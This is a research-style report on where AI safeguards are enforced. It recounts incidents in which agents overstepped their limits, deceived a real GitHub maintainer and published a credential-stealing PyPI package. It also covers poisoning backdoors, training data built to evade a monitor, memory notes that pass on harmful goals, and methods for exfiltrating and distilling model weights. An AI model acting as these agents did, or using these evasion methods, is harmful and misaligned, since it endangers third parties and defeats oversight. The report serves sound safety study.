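The virtual machines enforced a boundary around AISI's systems, but the harm would have occurred when a stranger accepted the code. GitHub's ordinary review process, which nobody had designed to contain an AI, prevented it. The review worked because Demir tested the code, and although the denials and the second account could make him doubt his reading of it, they couldn't change what it did.

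In one respect, he was in a weaker position than Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, who knew that the other player was arguing for an AI's release and could treat every message with suspicion. Demir and the maintainer had never agreed to guard anything and did not know that an AI was involved. Bostrom and the other writers on boxing mostly imagined an operator who decides whether to let the AI out, but an agent with an email account can look for someone less prepared.

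One refusal is little evidence that people generally resist such pressure. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The number of runs is also not a good guide to how often an agent will behave like this. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

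Another maintainer, who worked on the charting library matplotlib, had already faced a different kind of pressure. After he rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, as Anthropic recounts in its research on misbehaving agents. The agent used its own identity in public, so he at least knew he was dealing with an agent.

### What the agent believed

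In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the developers as characters in the exercise and at other times appeared to recognise that it was on the real internet. The answer affects the remedy, because clearer information might have stopped the agent if it sincerely mistook the developers for part of the test.

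Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. During a long task, the program around the model periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

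Once about four facts about harm had been added, the model more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every sample. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 samples. The prohibition may have been less effective in a summary than it would have been in the user's instructions, where such limits normally appear.

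The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the goal of completing the task influences what the model concludes about the facts. They call their evidence for the cause indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

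Anthropic also replayed the run for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's findings. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. These early replays seem to conflict with AISI's findings, but in replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

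A difference in timing could reconcile the two sets of experiments. Anthropic made its successful edit before the model had chosen its plan, whereas AISI made its edits as the model was about to carry the plan out. Anthropic suggests that the model develops a kind of momentum. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the methods also differed in other ways, with Anthropic editing the model's own reasoning and AISI editing a summary. If it is right, a warning about real people does far more good at the start of a task than after the agent has begun to act.

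AISI then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. The newer Anthropic models did clearly better on this test, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. AISI could not determine how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation the models believed was real. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results.

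These findings limit what a human supervisor can learn by asking. In the replays of the original incident, six of the seven models often continued an attack that, when questioned separately, they described as harmful. A supervisor who asked such a model about its plan could get an honest and correct answer, and the model might still continue the attack. A supervisor who read the model's reasoning instead might find a confident statement that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions appear justified.

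### Approval prompts as enforcement by people

Many agents ask a human for approval before they act. This makes the user an enforcement point, because the action runs only if the user agrees. The prompt is well timed, since it comes before the action takes effect, but it is much less certain that the user can recognise a harmful request.

Claude Code launched with this defence. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. It writes that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, which engineers call approval fatigue.

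The 93% figure is an overall approval rate, though it is easy to misread as a failure rate. Suppose 10,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. Careful users might refuse all 10 and also refuse 690 harmless requests, perhaps because they wanted that work done differently. Careless users might approve all 10 and refuse 700 harmless requests. Both groups would have approved 9,300 requests, or 93%. When harmful requests are this rare, the overall rate contains almost no information about how many of them people catch. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the harmful requests, would have approved 99.9%.

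To measure how well approval prompts protect users, a company would have to insert requests it knows are harmful and count how many of them users refuse. It could also test for fatigue directly by comparing how users respond to their first prompt of the day and their fiftieth. The 93% approval rate shows that users rarely refuse, so they have to spot the few requests they would refuse among many routine ones.

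People are likely to perform poorly under those conditions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a command is a different task from searching a picture, so these numbers won't carry over, but permission prompts also come in long runs where the right answer is the same each time, in this case "yes".

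Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox to Claude Code, where the agent can write to its workspace without asking. This cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. In the example above, 10,000 requests would become 1,600. If all 10 harmful requests were still among them, the harmful share would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 160, and users would have more time to review each request.

But whether the user sees a prompt depends on which boundary an action crosses, not on how much harm it might do. The agent still asks the user before contacting an unknown server, but no longer asks before running a command that ruins the files in the workspace, because the sandbox permits it. The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful actions before and after the change.

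Users also change how they supervise. Anthropic's data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent has gone off course. This may be a better use of their attention, since the purpose of a series of commands is often clearer than the purpose of one. However, they lose the chance to review each action before it runs. Interrupting an agent after a bad action can prevent the next one, but that would have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its database in a single call.

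An approval prompt also protects only against actions that wait for it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command into a shared project. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so even an attentive user had no chance to refuse. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

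Anthropic now also offers an automatic mode in which a program approves the safer actions. The company reports that this mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, before they run. The program doesn't get tired, but nobody can say whether it is better or worse than a tired person without testing human reviewers on the same actions.

Anthropic decided not to rely on users to judge commands in Claude Cowork, which is meant for office workers. A programmer can usually tell that a command will delete every temporary file in a folder, but most office workers can't, so their approval wouldn't be a meaningful check. The limits of Cowork's virtual machine apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. Users still choose which folder to share and which outside services to connect, and they know enough to make those choices.

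## Outputs that other systems install, run or learn from

The malicious code that an agent submitted to a GitHub project did no harm because a person had to accept it first. Many systems that receive AI output use it without a person's approval. Build programs install packages by name, training programs learn from whatever files their operators supply, and agents load their own old notes at the start of a session.

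A malicious program does no harm until something runs it. The sandbox where a model writes it may prevent it from doing anything, and a check there can correctly find that no harm has occurred. The danger comes from downstream systems, meaning any that later run, store, trust or learn from the output. If a company's server installs the program, the program can use whatever the server can reach, including passwords the model never had. The enforcement point is then on the producer's machine, while the harm occurs on the receiver's, and the two machines may belong to organisations that are unaware of each other.

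### A malicious package on a public registry

In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. It found a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's simulated computers would install it. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, so the package went onto the real registry.

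Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a fuller account from September, traces the run through nearly 1,900 actions. The model settled on its plan within the first 70 and published the package after about 1,400. In between, it looked for an email provider that PyPI would accept and a phone number, and tried to get money to pay for the number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that the model did not know existed. The package's hidden code sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

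| Party | Its check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its test partner | A prompt saying there was no internet access | The network was open |
| PyPI, at registration | An email address from a provider it had not blocked | The model found a free disposable one |
| PyPI, after publication | Automated security systems | They removed the package within about an hour |
| Security companies | Installing new packages in sandboxes to look for malware | One scanner leaked its credentials |
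| The affected company's database | A valid credential | The model had one |

Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems were security companies' sandboxes, so the package may never have reached an ordinary user. These sandboxes run suspect code in order to protect other people. At one company, the code could read a working credential while it ran, so the harm occurred during the check itself.

PyPI removed the package, which stopped further installations. The name probably limited the spread too, because it came from a made-up company's instructions and hardly anyone had a reason to install the package except to scan it. But removing a package does not revoke credentials it has already stolen, and the model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

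The model's own judgement could also have served as a check. In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had believed the registry was simulated, but in September it said it was no longer confident of this. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the run, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only 1%. In replays of the run, editing the record to make the internet look more real changed what the model said but did not significantly change what it did. The model abandoned the original upload route only when the record explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

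The model's stated reasons would also have misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, but in tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would also have blocked it, but Anthropic had left such filters off to measure what the model could do.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A package causes harm when somebody runs it, but training data can cause harm much later, in conversations with no visible connection to the data. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation.

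In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

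Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only four animals. For the effect to occur, the teacher and student also had to start from the same underlying model.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of parameters to a model and trains only those. The effect faded if the added set was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the rate was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for a model without this training.

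These results make accidental transmission look less likely, but they don't show that only LoRA can cause it. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's training method. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a later study, also found transmission in Google's small Gemma model when all its parameters were trained, although in most of those runs the trait vanished as training continued.

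A filter that checks the meaning of text cannot catch this, because the signal is in how often the teacher chooses certain numbers. Suppose an instruction raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.2%. That number would appear in about 9.6% of ordinary ten-number lists and 11.4% of the teacher's, so a single list provides almost no evidence of the instruction. But 5,000 lists contain 50,000 numbers, and that number would appear about 600 times instead of 500. If the choices are independent, chance would typically move the count by only about 22.

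A statistical test could therefore detect the difference if the auditor had enough ordinary lists from the same model to compare. The test would not show what the difference meant, because two harmless sources also differ statistically and an excess of one number does not point to cats. The student is affected because it shares the teacher's starting parameters. According to Nief and colleagues, it learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers partly by reproducing the bias that generated them.

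### Harmful data that passes a screen

Reading training data for meaning can also fail when the data has a meaning. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed Claude to write training data that would both make a small research model misaligned and pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by placing the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

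Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that this happened in every run and that the data got past a threshold the monitor applied to each example separately. After training, the models sought more autonomy and drafted exemptions from compliance rules. Anthropic reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

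The game deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker could not normally practise against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But the experiment does show that a set of examples can teach something that a monitor does not detect in any single example.

Clarke and colleagues found that even auditing a whole file may not be enough, because the file's effect can depend on the other files in the training set. They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no one.

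This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so more training does not explain the backdoor. The effect also did not depend on hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, the students learned to use outdated bird names when answering a user called Michael, and began to answer him like someone from the 19th century. With 600 such examples, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael showed this persona. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names, written for other users, raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma.

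Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the original data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the larger feature, and the link has no effect in a chat without number lists. The added examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger is

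L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned examples were enough for Gemma without any clean data.

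Earlier experiments seemed to show the opposite. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning. The trigger may explain the difference. When they removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested. Dilution seems to strengthen a trait only when the poisoned examples contain a marker that the clean ones lack.

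A safety technique can create a trigger for bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting bad behaviour to the training examples that contain it, so that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at graded tasks, all with such an instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training data were these examples and the rest were ordinary answers without the instruction. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under a normal prompt, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

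All of this work used small models, mostly with LoRA, and did not cover pretraining. It still undermines the practice of approving each dataset separately. A supplier can honestly check its own file and find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on a combination that only the receiver assembles.

### Instructions left for a later session

Agents can also pass instructions to one another without any training, through notes they keep between sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with a harmful goal could leave it for a later agent to carry out. In one scenario, the first agent's instructions led it to regard a folder of documentation as dangerous. It could only read files, so it left a note in its memory. A second agent, with ordinary instructions, later read the note while saving some code changes. It had permission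 to delete files for this task, and it deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy of its operating procedures.

The permission check prevented the agent in the first session from deleting anything. But through the note, a second agent, in a session with more authority, took on the first agent's goal and became its confused deputy, using its own permissions on the first agent's behalf.

Das and colleagues ran 20 scenarios on 11 models. When the first agent's instructions stated the harmful goal, a later agent carried it out in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the instructions described only what the first agent valued, and zero when they were neutral. The researchers used an automated search to find instructions that produced the behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often today's agents would do this unprompted. They show how readily an ordinary agent accepts a goal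 from its own memory. In 53% of the runs where the later agent carried out a stated goal, its visible answers did not reveal the harmful action to the user.

Unrelated notes in the memory did not reliably stop the second agent from acting on the goal. Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 other sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight tests where these sessions added a lot of material to the memory, the second agent still acted on the goal almost as often as before. In one of the other three tests, an agent in an intervening session recognised the instruction as malicious and recorded a warning, which later agents followed.

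An auditor that read each note before storage reduced the success rate from 71% to 34% in a matched comparison. It worked better on clearly harmful goals than on goals that were wrong only in context, such as rewording an email the user had dictated. A note recommending such rewording can look like ordinary writing advice. Removing the memory tool reduced the rate further, to 11%. Some goals still got through because agents wrote them into ordinary files with names like "handover", which later agents sometimes opened.

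Agents can also leave text outside their operator's systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The operator does not control a website like this, so clearing an agent's memory would not remove its posts.

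How far harmful ideas will spread between agents remains uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites one study that found that this spread is currently easy to prevent, and another on a subliminal form of it that would be much harder to filter.

### What the receiver can do

A receiver can quarantine new material before using it. A company that installed only packages at least a day old would have avoided the one Mythos 5 published, which was gone after an hour. But waiting helps only if somebody examines the package in the meantime, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

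Waiting does not make poisoned training data easier to recognise, so a developer has to quarantine and test the trained model instead. A hidden trigger can defeat those tests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoored models that produced the attacker's output for 0.0% of ordinary prompts on a test of writing shell commands, at every stage after the initial training. Testers who know what was in the training data can do better by including its distinctive features in their prompts, and they may not need the exact trigger. In Clarke's cheating experiment, an instruction that only resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, about twice the rate under a normal prompt.

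Provenance, a record of where material came from, helps a receiver who has reason to trust some sources more than others, but it can't establish that the material is safe. A correct record for the malicious package would have listed the account that published it, but a company would still have had to know not to trust that account. For model-written data, knowing the source would let a developer avoid training a student on output from a teacher with the same starting parameters. This would block transmission through number lists but not through the bird names, which came from a book. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that identify each source before mixing datasets, so that these markers can't become triggers, but they haven't tested this.

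The provenance of a note in memory is correct, since the agent did write it, but still misleading. An operator could treat every note as untrusted, but Das and colleagues warn that this might make agents much less useful, since memory is meant to let an agent rely on what it learned before.

The most direct protection against received code is to run it where there are no credentials to steal. If the security company's scanner had done this, it could have run the package without giving the model a way into the database. This works well for inspection, but software that a company installs to do a job often needs a password or access to customer data. The company then has to decide whether to trust the code, and a harmless test run is limited evidence because the code may behave differently once it has something to steal.

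Operators can apply the same principle to agents by giving each session only the permissions its task needs. The agent that deleted the documentation had been asked to save code changes, which it could have done without permission to delete an unrelated folder. In the email scenario, however, the harmful action used the same permission as the task. The user wanted the agent to send an email, and it sent one with the wording changed.

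## Guarded model weights and open interfaces

Companies use distillation because it passes on ability, though it can also pass on unwanted traits. Laboratories put heavy security around a model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model. But a rival that collects enough of the model's answers can train its own model to imitate them without access to the weights.

Training sets these numbers, and a program uses them to work out what text should come next. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. A thief could do so without paying to train it and without the protections that the laboratory runs around it, such as filters on questions and answers, account bans and logs. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is part of the weights, but whoever holds them can train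 it away.

### How laboratories guard the file

In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for its model weights. For example, two people must authorise access, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also includes plans for access that expires and fake weights that reveal intruders who touch them.

A server must load the weights into memory to answer a question, and confidential computing is meant to protect them there. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor can also prove to a remote system which software it is running before that system releases the key that decrypts the weights. This hinders an attacker who has taken over the operating system, but the model's answers still have to leave the server in a form customers can read.

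How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for RAND, an American research organisation. Their report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company that one of the co-authors runs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the levels roughly as follows:

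| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, notes that laboratories do not publish a security level for themselves. Anthropic's policies give some indication of its level. Its ASL-3 standard, adopted with Claude Opus 4, is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers outside governments. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, making it narrower on that point than RAND's third level.

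Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It only recommends security near SL4, and does so for the whole industry, for example once a model could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to that level of security alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy required a pause if Anthropic could not put the necessary protections in place, but that the company now thinks falling behind less careful rivals would itself be bad for safety.

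SL5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for it, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

### How long the file takes to leave

An egress allowlist restricts where data may go, and a bandwidth limit restricts how much can leave in a given time. Because model weights are large, a bandwidth limit makes them slow to steal. For example, a 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out at 1 megabyte a second. If the defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the transfer each day, the thief would finish undetected about 30% of the time.

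Compression weakens this defence. A company that compresses its own model needs the result to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold. They repaired it with roughly 0.01% as much training data as the original needed, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The same repair training starting from random numbers produced a model that scored at chance, so the ability must have come from the compressed file.

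In the example, 16-fold compression cuts the transfer from 23 days to about 35 hours and raises the thief's chance of success to 93%. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models could be compressed 100-fold or more, which would bring the time below six hours. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model match the originals, but they tested repaired models only at much smaller sizes.

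A limit of 1 megabyte a second also allows only 86 gigabytes a day, less than the hundreds of gigabytes that Rinberg and colleagues estimate as normal daily traffic for a company serving AI models. An attacker who controls a server can send the weights out in this traffic by hiding pieces of them in the wording of answers to the attacker's own accounts. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, the attacker could extract a 1-terabyte model in about a day.

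The proposed defence is to recompute the model's answers on a separate, trusted server. The words a model chooses depend on its weights, the prompt and a random seed, so the server can check whether the model would have produced them. Small differences between machines still leave some room for hidden data. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the amount that could be hidden to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. At that rate, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing.

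Secrets smaller than model weights can still leak. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a check that runs after every response. The check missed some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 2-terabyte file would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, which fits in a few long answers.

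These checks establish that the model itself produced an answer. A rival that plans to train on the answers wants them to come from the model, so every exchange in a distillation campaign would pass.

### Copying through customer accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

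Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven laboratories. For five of them it gives these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
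| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The other two companies used the trade in stored conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to record customers' questions and the American models' answers.

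If each answer to Alibaba ran to 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, the whole campaign would have come to 0.9 terabytes, less than half the size of the 2-terabyte weights file, at an average of 0.11 megabytes a second over three months. Answers with written reasoning may have been several times longer, but even then a bandwidth limit would not have detected anything unusual, because the data left as answers to customers.

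Detection depends on patterns across many accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Any customer might send it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical details of the requests helped Anthropic link accounts to particular companies. Checking accounts one at a time would reveal much less. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account sent about 860, which is too many for a person typing but plausible for an automated programming agent.

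Anthropic's responses include banning accounts, blocking requests that its classifiers recognise as extraction, and requiring some users to prove their identity. Bans alone slowed Alibaba very little. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Claude also summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, because the full version is better training material. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around an earlier form of this protection by saving the reference that Claude returned in place of its reasoning and having Claude expand it in a new session.

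The US government made similar accusations in September, in a joint security advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies name six companies, adding StepFun to Anthropic's list and leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They advise American laboratories to share their findings, because the campaigns spread requests over several providers. They also advise laboratories to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Innocent customers can complain if they are banned, but they may never find out that they are receiving slightly worse answers.

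China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions about an earlier accusation in June. They instead cite Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who sees the claims as an attempt to hold back competitors.

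Distillation is common, and Anthropic distils its own models. Its complaint is about the false accounts and the broken terms of service. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic has identified the right companies, because most of the evidence is in its own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

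### How much an imitation gains

The published evidence on this is weak. Brown and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, write that models distilled through queries alone usually perform significantly worse than the original. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores to show how close the imitation comes. The American agencies say distillation made development much faster and cheaper for the accused companies. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. All of these companies also do their own training, so the quality of their models does not show how much came from Claude.

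Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. General reasoning ability carries over from one field to another, so a filter that blocked every exchange on dangerous topics could still let through the material that makes the distilled model dangerous. The distilled model is also unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

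Filters do help when a rival wants answers about the dangerous subject itself. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area than Anthropic's other public models. It gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because its employees judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

A competitor can also learn a laboratory's methods without access to its models' weights or answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can pass on some technical insights in a brief conversation, which neither a bandwidth limit nor an account ban would prevent.

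### Harmful work for paying customers

Customers can use a model to break into computers without copying its weights. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking operator, whom it links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, using Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator's AI agents monitored whether security products detected the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Claude ran on Anthropic's own servers during this work, and the weights remained there.

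Other customers were criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The group also stole AI access keys from its victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic says it disrupted all these operations, but several had already succeeded. The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records.

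Refusing each harmful request as it arrives could prevent such thefts, but many steps in an attack are ordinary programming. A customer might ask in one session for a program that finds documents, in another for one that compresses them, and in a third for one that uploads them to a server. Together these programs make a backup tool or a tool for stealing files, depending on whose computer the customer runs them on, and the provider may never learn whose it is.

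A provider can look for such plans by examining a customer's requests together, which means keeping and analysing more of every customer's conversations. It can also try to link accounts that belong to the same person. Neither helps much if the customer divides the work between companies. Zhipu did this in its hacking campaign, in which another laboratory's model solved the problems and Claude mainly graded the solutions, so each company had only part of the work in its logs. An attacker can also use a model on a private computer for the most revealing step, such as combining the pieces.

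### When the weights are public

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once they do, safeguards in a hosted service protect only the people who still use that service. However good the service's filter is, it has no effect on a copy running on somebody else's computer, because requests to that copy never pass through the filter. The company also cannot ban people who run their own copies, and it cannot recall those copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

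An account ban can do little once the work has moved elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other AI models on local machines, so the surveillance could continue even if Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

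Local models have advantages too. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. The requests contained confidential company documents and working passwords. A customer who had run a downloaded model on a private machine would have avoided this. Checks that do not depend on the model, such as DNA suppliers screening orders, also remain in place.

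Stealing a model's weights would remove the same safeguards as publishing them, but without the laboratory having decided that this was acceptable. This is the best reason to guard the weights even though so much can pass through the interface. A distillation campaign takes weeks or months, during which the provider can close accounts and make the answers less useful for training, and it produces an imitation of uncertain quality. A thief gets an exact copy and can immediately run it without the provider's filters, bans or monitoring.

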